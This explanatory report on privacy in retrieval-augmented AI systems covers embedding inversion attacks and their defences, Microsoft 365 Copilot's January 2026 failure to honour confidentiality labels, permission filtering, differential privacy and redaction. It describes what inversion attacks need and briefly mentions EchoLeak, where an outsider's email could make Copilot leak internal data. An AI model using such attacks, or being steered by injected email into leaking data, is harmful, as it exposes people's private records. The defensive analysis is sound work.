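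Elaasar and Lopes reported that prose reconstructed by the attack scored at least 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. This is weak evidence of leakage, because English sentences that are barely related often score high on BERTScore, and the study included no unrelated texts for comparison. The study also did not measure how many names, numbers or other sensitive details the attack recovered.

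The results come from one training run per model, so small differences between models could be due to chance. A stronger attack could also recover more text, since the 2026 attack made at most five revisions and followed one candidate, whereas the best 2023 attack made 50 and followed several. With GTR-base, the 2023 attack recovered 92% of its Wikipedia passages and the 2026 attack recovered 9%. The training texts also differed, so the extra searching explains only part of that gap.

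### What an attacker needs

Vec2Text requires the stolen vectors, access to the embedding model that made them, and a large set of texts with their vectors for training. Anyone with access to the model can produce the training set by embedding public text. At 2023 prices, embedding 5 million 70-token passages with OpenAI's model cost $35. Computing power costs more. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 61 hours on five professional graphics cards for each commercial model.

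Keeping the embedding model's name secret helps only a little. The length of the vectors narrows the choice, since text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers by default and mistral-embed 1,024. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) showed that an outsider can also identify the model by sending queries and noting which documents come back. With three documents returned per query, any one of 11 strings of random characters was enough to tell 13 models apart. The outsider needs a copy of the same documents, so the method suits public collections. However, an operator may well use the same model for its public help pages and its private files.

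More recent attacks need less:

- **Few known pairs.** *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings, then learns a linear map that carries the stolen vectors into the same space. With about 1,000 known pairs, its reconstructions scored 41 to 46 out of 100 for words shared in the same order, including on two OpenAI models. That is partial recovery.
- **No known pairs.** In *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes sentences, and the attack adjusts its map as it compares them with the stolen vector. It needs no training, but it must be able to query the embedding model.
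- **No repeated queries.** Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reconstructs text without embedding each guess. A limit on requests to the embedding service would not slow that stage of the attack.
- **No pairs and no access to the model.** Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one. It relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns.

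Vec2vec gives much rougher results than Vec2Text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o classified the reconstructions of 80% of 50 Enron emails as revealing something about the original. One message about trades on a given date came out as a fragment about "future transactions" and somebody called John. For each medical record, the researchers used the translated vector to pick ten likely conditions from a list of 2,673. When the two models had different underlying architectures, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records.

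The attack also needs many vectors. It worked almost as well with 50,000 as with a million, but with 10,000 it matched only 1% of texts correctly. A hospital's store of 200 corrections would be too small, whereas Vec2Text can work on a single vector once the attacker has trained it.

### Noise, rounding and secret transformations

The simplest defence adds noise, a small random number, to every number in a vector. There must be enough noise to prevent recovery of the text, but not so much that it ruins the search. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several noise levels with their own defence in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, using the first 32 tokens of scientific abstracts. They measured how well the search ranks relevant documents and how far the words of the reconstruction overlap with the original, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

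| Protection | Retrieval quality | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.935 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.242 | 0.847 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.363 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 0.206 | 0.220 |
| Ten shadow queries per document | 0.281 | 0.277 |

The useful range of noise is narrow. In the 2023 tests by Morris and colleagues, noise of λ = 0.1 reduced retrieval quality on a collection of web passages from 0.647 to zero, because noise at that level is nearly three times as long as the vector it is added to. A GTR-base vector has 768 numbers and a total length of 1. Random noise of size λ on each number has a total length of about λ × √768, which is 0.28 for λ = 0.01 and 2.8 for λ = 0.1.

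Rounding the stored numbers is easier than adding noise because there is no noise level to tune. Seputis and colleagues stored each number in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. On a collection of arguments, a score for how closely word sequences in the recovered text matched the original fell from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, with no loss of retrieval quality. On short questions from the website Quora, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3, so rounding may protect the questions in a feedback store least.

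In all these tests, the attack model was trained on clean vectors. An attacker who trains on noisy or rounded ones might recover more. Both defences also leave the subject of the text exposed, because search would not work without it. An attacker with access to the embedding model can embed "Maria Keller takes apixaban" and look for stored vectors close to it, without reconstructing any text.

Another proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the search still works, but an attacker can undo the change by rescaling each vector to length 1. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by a secret 7 gives (21, 28), and both rescale to (0.6, 0.8). Feng and colleagues therefore treat this defence as no protection. A secret rotation of all the vectors would also preserve the angles between them, and rescaling would not undo it. However, a rotation is a linear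 map, which is what ALGEN learns from about 1,000 known pairs, so this defence should fail against an attacker who has those pairs.

### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues' own defence, published in September 2026, replaces each document's stored vector with the vectors of ten "shadow queries", which are different questions or search phrases that the document could answer. A language model writes the queries. The system embeds them, stores their vectors in random order, and keeps a separate list of which document each belongs to. A user's question retrieves the document whose shadow queries it most resembles.

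Across ten collections, the average word overlap between the reconstruction and the original was 0.91 with no defence, 0.40 with noise of 0.01 and 0.27 with shadow queries. An attacker who knew about the defence, gathered the ten most similar vectors and had a language model combine the results reached an overlap of 0.34. Retrieval quality changed little on most collections, but fell from 0.41 to 0.34 on the collection of arguments and from 0.91 to 0.85 on the collection of Quora questions.

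The privacy gain is smaller than these figures suggest. In plain text, the shadow queries had an average overlap of 0.28 with their documents, almost the same as the reconstructions, so the attack may have recovered many of the queries nearly in full. Each query covers only a small part of its document, which protects the rest but helps little if that part is sensitive. A language model given Mrs Keller's clinic letter could easily write "apixaban dose for Maria Keller, aged 84", a short query that reveals her name, age and medication. Removing her name before generating the queries would deal with this better than the substitution does.

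### Encrypted search and private queries

Shadow queries and noise on the stored vectors don't protect the user's question. The hosting company receives the question's vector with every search and could try to recover the question from it. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, can protect both the stored vectors and the question. Cosine similarity suits this well because, for vectors of length 1, it requires only multiplication and addition. The operator encrypts the stored vectors and each question's vector, the hosting company computes encrypted scores, and the operator decrypts the scores to see which documents match. Morris and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal of this kind for text embeddings by Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh.

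Encrypted search need not reduce retrieval quality much, since the scores stay nearly the same. Its main drawback is speed. Encrypted arithmetic is far slower than ordinary arithmetic, and a server that can't identify which vectors are close to a question generally has to score more of them. If the operator requests the matching document from the same company after the search, that request can also reveal which document matched. The operator can avoid this by keeping the documents itself or by using private information retrieval, which fetches an entry without revealing to the server which one it was.

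Ordinary disk encryption adds much less overhead, but it protects data only if someone steals the disk. A running database decrypts its contents for anyone it allows to query it, so disk encryption would not have stopped My Jedai's open database from leaking the Canva survey.

### The text beside the vector

Most retrieval systems store the text beside its vector, so an intruder who gets one usually gets both. AnythingLLM, a free application for building such systems, keeps documents in a vector database on the user's machine by default. Adding noise to those vectors would make search slightly worse without protecting the text stored beside them.

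Protecting vectors helps only if the operator first moves the text to a separate store with its own login, leaving only a reference number beside each vector. The operator also has to check caches, backups and messages between services, which may hold copies of the vectors without the text. If the hospital deletes Mrs Keller's correction, it should delete the vectors too, whether or not the law counts them as personal data, because someone may be able to recover her name from the one made from her 75-character question.

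## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, documents and chats. In January 2026, customers found its chat feature summarising emails labelled confidential, although their organisations had set a policy to exclude them. Copilot had failed to apply the restriction to messages in two mail folders, and the incident involved no break-in or exposed database.

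Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). It affected the chat's "Work" tab. Microsoft's service notice CW1226324, dated February 3, attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seemed unaffected.

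Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, and the rollout was still under way on February 10. In a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, the company said it had deployed the fix to enterprise customers worldwide. It did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected. It is also unclear whether a recent update introduced the fault or it had been there all along.

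Affected organisations could easily miss the fault. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros learned of it from a reader's comment, after the fix had reached the writer's own system. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service staff in England. According to TahawulTech (2026), the health service told the BBC that any drafts and sent emails Copilot processed stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed.

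### Permissions and labels

Two separate controls applied to these emails. Permissions determine who may open an item, while sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", indicate how people and software should handle it. An organisation can also set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that forbids Copilot from processing items with a certain label, even for someone who has permission to read them.

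Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested such a policy after the fix by sending a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The person asking had written the email, so only the label prevented Copilot from disclosing it.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because Copilot summarised messages from a user's own mailbox for that same user. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent messages presumably included earlier emails from other people in the same thread. But the user would normally have received those too.

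However, the policy was meant to limit Copilot's processing of emails, not to stop people reading their own mail. An organisation might use it because a contract forbids AI processing of a client's documents, or because a summary is easy to paste into the wrong message. The fault defeated both purposes. Microsoft also stores Copilot's prompts and replies, according to the Dutch municipalities' information security service, IBD (2025), so a summary of a confidential email could stay in the chat history after the fix.

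Microsoft conceded that Copilot's behaviour did not match its intended design, which excludes protected content. Its claim that data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because although the settings were still in place, Copilot did not follow them in two folders.

An administrator can test the policy by placing a labelled message containing an invented codeword in each folder the policy covers, asking Copilot about the codeword, and repeating the test after updates. Sent Items is an obvious folder to include, since it normally holds a copy of any confidential email the user has sent. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, also recommends testing labels in both email and documents.

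In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduced a standard message that tells users when a policy has restricted content. Users can now more easily tell when a block has worked, but a failure like the one in January would still produce an ordinary answer with no warning.

### Old permissions become easier to exploit

SLM Rijk, which manages the Dutch government's dealings with Microsoft and other large suppliers, explains in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) that Copilot relies on an organisation's existing permissions, so good access management is essential. Schafer (2026) writes in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* that permissions often outlast the project or job that justified them.

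Suppose someone in personnel saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 in a folder that was mistakenly open to all staff. For years, a colleague could find it only by knowing about the folder or searching for the right words. With an assistant that searches by meaning, the colleague can ask "Is my pay normal for my team?" and get the figures without knowing the file exists.

*Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Many organisations still deploy such tools without checking permissions first. Schafer cites software company Syskit's survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK, in which 76% said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% reported a thorough review of permissions beforehand.

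*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Syskit and CoreView both sell tools for managing Microsoft 365, so they benefit from such worries.

Microsoft offers reports that help find public links, groups with too many members, and files that no longer inherit their site's permissions. An administrator can also hide a whole site from Copilot while someone reviews it. Labels can protect individual files in the meantime, but only if somebody applies them. IBD says most Dutch municipalities do not use Microsoft's labelling tools because they take so much time and effort. Neither permissions nor labels would stop Copilot from using an unlabelled salary file in an open folder.

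### Filtering before or after the search

A system can apply permissions before or after the similarity search. Filtering before the search works like this:

1. While indexing a document, the system attaches the list of groups that may read it to every chunk.
2. When a question arrives, the system looks up the user's groups.
3. The retriever searches only the chunks that at least one of those groups may read.
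4. The system passes the k best matches to the model.

If A_i is the set of groups that may read chunk i, and G_u is the set of groups that user u belongs to, the retriever searches only the chunks for which

A_i ∩ G_u ≠ ∅

meaning that the two sets have at least one group in common.

If a system filters after the search, it ranks all the chunks, takes the top k, and then removes those the user may not read. This is easier to add to an existing system, but forbidden chunks take up places in the top k.

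Suppose a sales employee asks a company's assistant, "Will the reorganisation cost me my job?" These are the nine closest passages.

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft list of redundancies | 0.91 | Personnel |
| 2 | Email to the company's lawyer | 0.89 | Personnel |
| 3 | Board minutes | 0.86 | Board |
| 4 | Staff announcement | 0.84 | Everyone |
| 5 | Note on a colleague's severance pay | 0.82 | Personnel |
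| 6 | Dates of consultation meetings | 0.79 | Everyone |
| 7 | Guide to moving to another department | 0.77 | Everyone |
| 8 | Letter from staff representatives | 0.74 | Everyone |
| 9 | Redundancy pay policy | 0.71 | Everyone |

Retrieving the top five passages and then filtering them leaves only the staff announcement, so the model may give a thin answer or fill the gaps from its training data. Filtering before the search yields passages 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which would give the employee information about the meetings, other jobs and redundancy pay.

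The operator could instead retrieve more passages before filtering, but it is hard to know how many. In this example, nine would be enough. If a user may read one in five passages and permissions are unrelated to rank, a top-5 search leaves one usable passage on average, and none in 0.8^5 = 33% of cases. The system would need to retrieve about 25 passages to have five left on average.

Filtering afterwards can also reveal that a document exists. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny was harmless because the user had written the email. If an assistant told the sales employee that it had found a redundancy list but could not show it, the employee would learn something important. When a user lacks permission to see a document, the assistant should answer as if the document did not exist.

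To save time, many vector databases compare a query with only some of the stored vectors. Filtering by permission before the search can therefore make it slower or cause it to miss good matches if the user is allowed to read very few of the documents. A system that filters after the search must do so before any reranker or model run by another company receives the text. Otherwise, the passages will already have left the organisation.

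An operator can also build separate indexes, such as one each for the board, personnel and all staff, and search only those the user may access. This resembles giving each user of an agent a separate memory, and it fits the separation of roles that German regulators recommend for data protection. Separate indexes work best with a few stable groups, because files shared across groups need extra copies or their own index. Ten departments can share files in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations, so a company where people share files freely will usually need a filter.

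### Permissions that change after indexing

The permission list attached to a chunk is a copy and can become outdated. Suppose the system refreshes its index every Sunday, and on Monday the owner of a salary file removes the sales department's access. The chunks still carry the old list, so the assistant could show salaries to sales staff for six more days.

If the system looks up a user's groups each time a question arrives, an employee's move from personnel to sales can take effect at once. To catch changes to files as well, the system can filter before the search and then check the selected passages against the source system just before building the prompt. A top-5 search then needs five extra checks per question. If the system drops a passage, it can take the next match.

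This second check cannot find a file that someone has just shared with the user, because the first filter still excludes it. The user may get a poorer answer until Sunday, but nothing leaks. Labels can become outdated in the same way, so the second check should cover them too.

Cached answers also need permission checks. If a personnel officer asks about redundancies and the system saves the answer, a sales employee who asks a similar question could receive it without the system running a search. The system should record which passages it used for each cached answer and check that the new user is allowed to read them before reusing the answer.

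### Answers and corrections that lose their restrictions

Like a cached answer, a stored correction can repeat a restricted document without its permissions. A cautious rule is that only people who may read every source may read the new text. If R(s) is the set of people who may read source s, then for an answer based on n sources

R(answer) = R(s_1) ∩ R(s_2) ∩ … ∩ R(s_n)

Suppose an answer combines board minutes that eight people may read with a personnel file that six may read, and two people may read both. Only those two should see the answer. If access to either source were enough, 8 + 6 − 2 = 12 people could read it, and ten of them would learn something from a document they may not open. Similarly, the new text should take the strictest label among its sources.

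It can be hard to tell which sources an answer used. A model may receive five passages and cite one, but take a fact from another. If the system counts only the cited passage as a source, it may release a restricted fact. Counting all five is safer for text that the system will store and reuse, though it will sometimes hide harmless answers.

Under the cautious rule, only people who may read Mrs Keller's clinic letter would see the correction about her. One restricted attachment could then keep useful advice from every other clinician. To avoid this, the hospital could share the general dosing rule as a separate entry, after someone has checked that it contains nothing from the letter.

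The system should store a link from each correction to its sources instead of copying their permissions. If the hospital later restricts the clinic letter, the same restriction automatically applies to the correction. If someone deletes the letter, its permissions are no longer available to check, so the system should hide the correction until a person has reviewed it.

### Emails from outsiders

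Permissions do not control what outsiders send to an organisation. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that meant an outsider's email could cause Copilot to leak an organisation's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Microsoft is introducing an optional policy that excludes emails from external or untrusted domains from Copilot's answers. A public preview was due in June 2026, but the company has postponed general release from January 2027 to June 2027. The policy will suit some teams less well, such as a sales department that needs answers about customers' emails.

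Microsoft also had to fix another critical flaw on its side, one that allowed attackers to obtain sensitive business information remotely, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht*. Customers had nothing to install, which is convenient but means they depend on Microsoft to find and repair such faults.

### SURF's assessment of Copilot

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to carry one out on the paid education version of Copilot, which can search an institution's internal documents.

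The first assessment, a 213-page report published in December 2024, found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot. A parallel assessment for the Dutch government also found four high risks, which IBD describes. SURF's later revision covers the same subjects.

| Risk | December 2024 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
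|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get complete, understandable data about their own use | High | Low | Below medium |
| Copilot generates false or incomplete personal data | High | Medium | Medium |
| Microsoft does not explain what usage data it collects | High | Low | Below medium |
| Long storage of usage data could let someone identify users | High | Medium | Medium |

The assessors intercepted Copilot's network traffic on Windows, on Macs and in web browsers. They found 208 types of telemetry events, which are automatic reports to Microsoft about how people use the software, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025).

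They also asked Copilot about international data transfers, with ten articles available in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage. Copilot suggested five recent papers with different titles, but gave the same SharePoint article as the source for all five. Such errors are a privacy problem when they concern a person, for instance when Copilot credits a researcher with a paper that does not exist.

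By September 2025, Microsoft had published more about the data it collects and explained why some fields in its replies to access requests were empty. SURF dropped its general advice against Copilot. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) still found two medium and nine low risks, and the low ratings apply only if institutions take the recommended precautions. These include setting clear rules on the use of generative AI, blocking Copilot's access to the search engine Bing, and monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data.

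SURF still considered 18 months too long to store usage data linked to a code instead of a name. The limit was an improvement, since IBD wrote in early 2025 that Microsoft could formally keep such data for as long as a user remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could exceed ten years for a long-serving employee. The assessors also objected that Microsoft had described the purpose of a new filter for workplace harms in only four sentences. Microsoft says the filter helps prevent Copilot from judging employees based on their workplace communications.

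SURF and SLM Rijk reassessed Copilot in 2026. According to Microsoft's account in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), both medium risks remain and the advice is unchanged. Microsoft maintains that customers can comply with the GDPR when using Copilot if users check its answers, and that the 18-month limit meets legal requirements.

None of the four original high risks concerned overly broad permissions or labels that fail. SLM Rijk treats access management as the customer's responsibility, so a favourable rating is little evidence that a particular university manages access to its files properly. The government assessment did recommend withholding Copilot licences from accounts with access to sensitive data such as personnel files. That would keep Copilot from processing those files for personnel staff, but it would not protect the salary spreadsheet in the open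 folder, because its owner does not know that the whole company has access.

In September 2026, the University of Twente announced a Copilot pilot for 250 staff. *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that SURF still saw some privacy risks and that the university wanted its data security fully in order before the first staff began. The university's security chief, Henk Swaters, said many staff were already using AI tools the university did not provide, and that it was better to offer a safe option than to hold them back.

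## Differential privacy, redaction and synthetic data in retrieval

Permission filters keep users from seeing records they aren't allowed to read, but some systems are meant to use those records to help the same users. For example, a hospital might want its patient chatbot to draw on other patients' records without exposing anyone in them. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect an answer. Redaction removes identifying details from the text, and synthetic data replaces the documents with newly written ones that carry similar information.

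### How differential privacy limits an answer

Let D be a store that contains Mrs Keller's record and D′ the same store without it. A system M, which chooses its words partly at random, satisfies differential privacy if for every set S of possible answers

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, and for every other record in the store.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much a patient's record can raise the probability of any answer. Leaving δ aside, adding the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. Suppose the system would recommend apixaban 20% of the time without the record. Adding it can raise this to at most 22.1% if ε is 0.1, and to 54% if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the maximum multiplier is about 22,000, which sets no useful limit on that answer.

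Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance in the definition. A system that published each record in full with probability δ and otherwise revealed nothing would still satisfy it. With 5,000 records and a δ of 0.001, that system would publish five records on average. An operator should therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε values of the answers add up, and so do the δ values. If a system gives 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 10. A tighter calculation, advanced composition, gives a total ε of about 5.9 for the same answers but adds 0.00001 to the total δ. The highest total an operator will accept is called the privacy budget.

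Language models use up a privacy budget quickly because they generate text one token at a time. Each token that depends on the documents reveals a little more about them, so a long answer uses more of the budget than a short one.

### Documents that vote on the next word

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, designed a system that pays only for the words that need the documents. With 50 voters, it works like this:

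1. The system retrieves the 50 most relevant documents and gives them at random to 50 copies of the model, one each.
2. Each copy reads the question, the answer so far and its own document, then votes for the next token.
3. Another copy suggests a token without seeing any document.
4. The system counts the votes for that suggestion and adds noise to both the count and the threshold of 25. If the count is above the threshold, it uses the suggestion and spends no budget.
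5. Otherwise, it adds noise to the vote counts of the leading tokens, publishes the winner and spends part of the budget.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the answer is complete or the budget runs out.

Removing one person's document changes at most one of the 50 votes, and the noise hides a change that small. Step 4 saves privacy budget on words that any model could supply. In one example, asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, a version that used budget on every word produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out before reaching "novel".

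Koga and colleagues used Wikipedia as the store and tested 100 questions from each of two public sets. They set δ at 0.0001 for each answer. The table shows how often the output contained a correct answer with the best settings for each budget.

| Model and question set | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 94% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 72% | 80% | 83% | 87% |
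| OPT 1.3B, TriviaQA | 48% | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| OPT 1.3B, Natural Questions | 29% | 43% | 47% | 53% |

With Llama on Natural Questions at ε = 10, the method scored 80% when it used privacy budget on only some words, compared with 64% when it used it on every word. Once ε reached 10, the method mostly outperformed the same models without documents.

The scores are probably higher than a hospital would get. The researchers left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents because they expected private methods to fail on them. The models had probably also seen Wikipedia in training, so they could answer many questions without the document store.

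An ε of 10 is also a weak guarantee. An attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a record is in the store could be right 99.995% of the time without violating the guarantee. In practice, a membership inference attack on a store of medical dialogues did no better than chance at this ε. That is encouraging, but unlike the formal guarantee, the result covers only one attack.

### A budget for each document

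The budgets in that table are for a single question. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Koga's method needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to give useful answers to a series of questions.

They reduced this by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question draws only on the budgets of documents that pass a relevance threshold, and the system stops using a document once its budget is gone. In the main tests, each document could help answer only one question. The system answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10 and usually outperformed a model without retrieval.

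The method works best when the questions need different documents. On a set of related questions, only 17.6% of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant. A second version, which uses a little of the privacy budget to adapt the threshold to each question, raised the share to 40.7%.

Under this rule, a store of corrections would lose its most useful entries first. If every clinician asks about apixaban, the system would answer the first clinician from the relevant entries and then drop them. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents. This uses no extra privacy budget, because differential privacy also covers anything computed from an answer the system has already released. But if the first answer was wrong, later users would get the mistake too.

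*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also saves privacy budget by privately selecting keywords and putting them in the final prompt instead of the documents. The model can then write an answer of any length from the keywords without using any more of the budget.

### Grislain's method and shared facts

In an ordinary top-k search, removing one record lets another take its place, so one person's data affects which other records the system uses. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, avoids this by choosing a similarity cut-off partly at random, aiming for about k documents, and using every document above it. The model then reads each document in a separate prompt. Grislain's method combines the probabilities the model assigns to each possible token across all the prompts, whereas Koga's counts one vote from each copy. It also includes a prompt with only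 public text, which steers the answer towards ordinary language.

Grislain tested it on about 5,000 synthetic patient records with invented diseases such as "Flumplenaxism". This is a better test than Wikipedia in one respect, because the model could not have already known the answers. With ε at about 5, accuracy became reasonable only when at least 100 records contained similar information.

This test used a δ of 0.001, which is high for a store of 5,000 records. As in the earlier example, a system could publish five whole records on average and still meet the guarantee. Grislain's method doesn't do that, but its formal guarantee is weaker than the value of ε suggests.

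### Random projection without a guarantee

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, give up the formal guarantee of differential privacy to get better answers. Their method multiplies every stored vector and every question's vector by the same secret random matrix, which can shorten each vector from 2,048 numbers to 100. Vectors of similar texts stay roughly similar, so the search still works, but it sometimes picks a close neighbour instead of the best match.

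They attacked their own system and Koga's with repeated extraction questions. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Store and model | Measure | No protection | Koga's method, ε = 10 | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | Items leaked | 217 | 0 | 3 |
| Web text, Llama 3 8B | Items leaked | 358 | 79 | 23 |
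| Court cases, Qwen3 4B | Leakage | 21.3% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Court cases, Qwen3 4B | F1 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Court cases, Llama 3 1B | Leakage | 37.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Court cases, Llama 3 1B | F1 | 97.2 | 42.4 | 66.7 |

Random projection took 0.08 seconds per token, the same as an unprotected system, while Koga's method took 2.80 seconds because it runs the model dozens of times for each token.

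The leakage figures are open to doubt because Llama 3 1B scored 32.8% on the court-case test with no store, compared with 2.2% with a store and random projection. The 32.8% cannot be leakage from a store, so the test must also be counting something else.

It is also unclear why the method should work so well. Yao and colleagues explain that the search may return a similar document instead of the one the attacker wanted. But in a standard retrieval system, the model still receives that document as plain text and could repeat it, which would expose a different person.

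In one test, an attacker asked which of two film directors was born first. The protected system correctly named Aleksander Ford but gave wrong birth dates for both men. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stayed hidden. In a hospital, an answer with the right conclusion but invented details could be dangerous.

The method assumes that attackers see only the system's written answers, but someone who stole the database would have the vectors and any text stored beside them. The projection is a linear map, like the secret rotation discussed earlier, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could learn to reverse it.

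### Facts that only one document contains

Differential privacy cannot both hide a record and reliably report a fact that appears only there. Suppose that Mrs Keller's correction is the only entry with a particular dosing rule, and that without it the model would give the right dose once in 1,000 answers. If δ is small enough to ignore, the chance of a right answer with her correction is at most

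e^ε × 0.001

At ε = 1 this is 0.27%. To be right 95% of the time, the system would need an ε of at least ln(0.95/0.001) ≈ 6.9 for that one answer. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so no method can avoid it.

Koga's voting system has the same problem. If one copy of the model reads the correction and 49 read other documents, the correction normally loses the vote. The method suits questions whose answers are supported by many records, such as which side effects patients often report. It suits a store of expert corrections much less well, because a correction may be valuable precisely when nobody else has written it.

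### People with more than one record

These guarantees protect one record, but a person may have several. Removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing n records can change it by at most e^(nε), which is a guarantee of nε for the person. If a clinician wrote five corrections, each protected at ε = 2, the clinician is protected at ε = 10. With Wu's total of ε = 10 for each document, the same clinician would be protected at ε = 50.

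The clinician's style or views might be recognisable from the corrections together, even if no single correction reveals much. The operator therefore has to define D and D′ as stores that differ in everything about one person. Koga and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to this definition, possibly with a loss of accuracy. Grislain recommends putting all the text about a person into one document where possible.

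Grouping entries by person is difficult in a store of corrections, where one entry can concern both a patient and the clinician who wrote it. If the hospital groups entries by clinician, and two clinicians have treated Mrs Keller, her details end up in two groups. If it groups them by patient, each clinician's entries are spread over many groups. To protect both, the system would have to allow for the removal of every entry that concerns either of them, which requires adding more noise.

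### Names that redaction misses

Redaction needs no privacy budget and leaves a fact usable even if it appears in only one document. *RedactionBench* (2026) defines redaction as masking only the sensitive characters in a text, rather than rewriting it. Because redaction doesn't generate new text, it can be light enough to run on a user's own device before anything is sent. In the benchmark's tests, small language models trained for the task did worse than still smaller models that only label words.

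*A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) measured both leakage and answer quality on 800 documents: 300 BBC articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 European Court of Human Rights cases. The researchers used Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, to identify names and other details. They tried deleting these details, replacing them with labels such as "PERSON", and replacing them with invented ones. They also tested three methods that reword text under differential privacy.

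The researchers applied each method either to the documents before they entered the store or to the finished answers. They compared summaries from protected and unprotected systems, using a language model to assess how much private information the summaries revealed.

Labels and a simple method that swaps individual words preserved the summaries best. Methods that used a language model to write replacement text, including the invented names, reduced quality considerably more. The simpler methods generally balanced privacy and quality better than those based on differential privacy. Results also depended on whether the protection ran before storage or after the answer.

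Redacting finished answers leaves the original names in the store, where an intruder could read them, and in the prompt, where the model's provider could read them. Redacting the documents first protects the store, the prompt and the answers, but it may make the documents harder to find. The experiment could not test for this because the researchers told the system which document to search each time.

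The paper illustrates a missed detail with a sentence about the novelist Toni Morrison, who was born in Lorain, Ohio. The redacted version hides her name and "Ohio" but keeps "Lorain". Even with her name fully hidden, a reader could identify her with one web search for a famous novelist born in Lorain.

The same example shows a weakness in the leakage score. The researchers give it 50 out of 100 for locations, because one of the two place names in the original appears in the output. But they instructed the judging model to measure what share of the places in the output came from the original, which would give 100. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating what share of names will leak.

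Some texts identify a person without naming them. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who says they have returned from the cancer department of a particular hospital and that chemotherapy is going well. Masking the hospital's name would help, but a colleague who knew about the appointment could still recognise the speaker.

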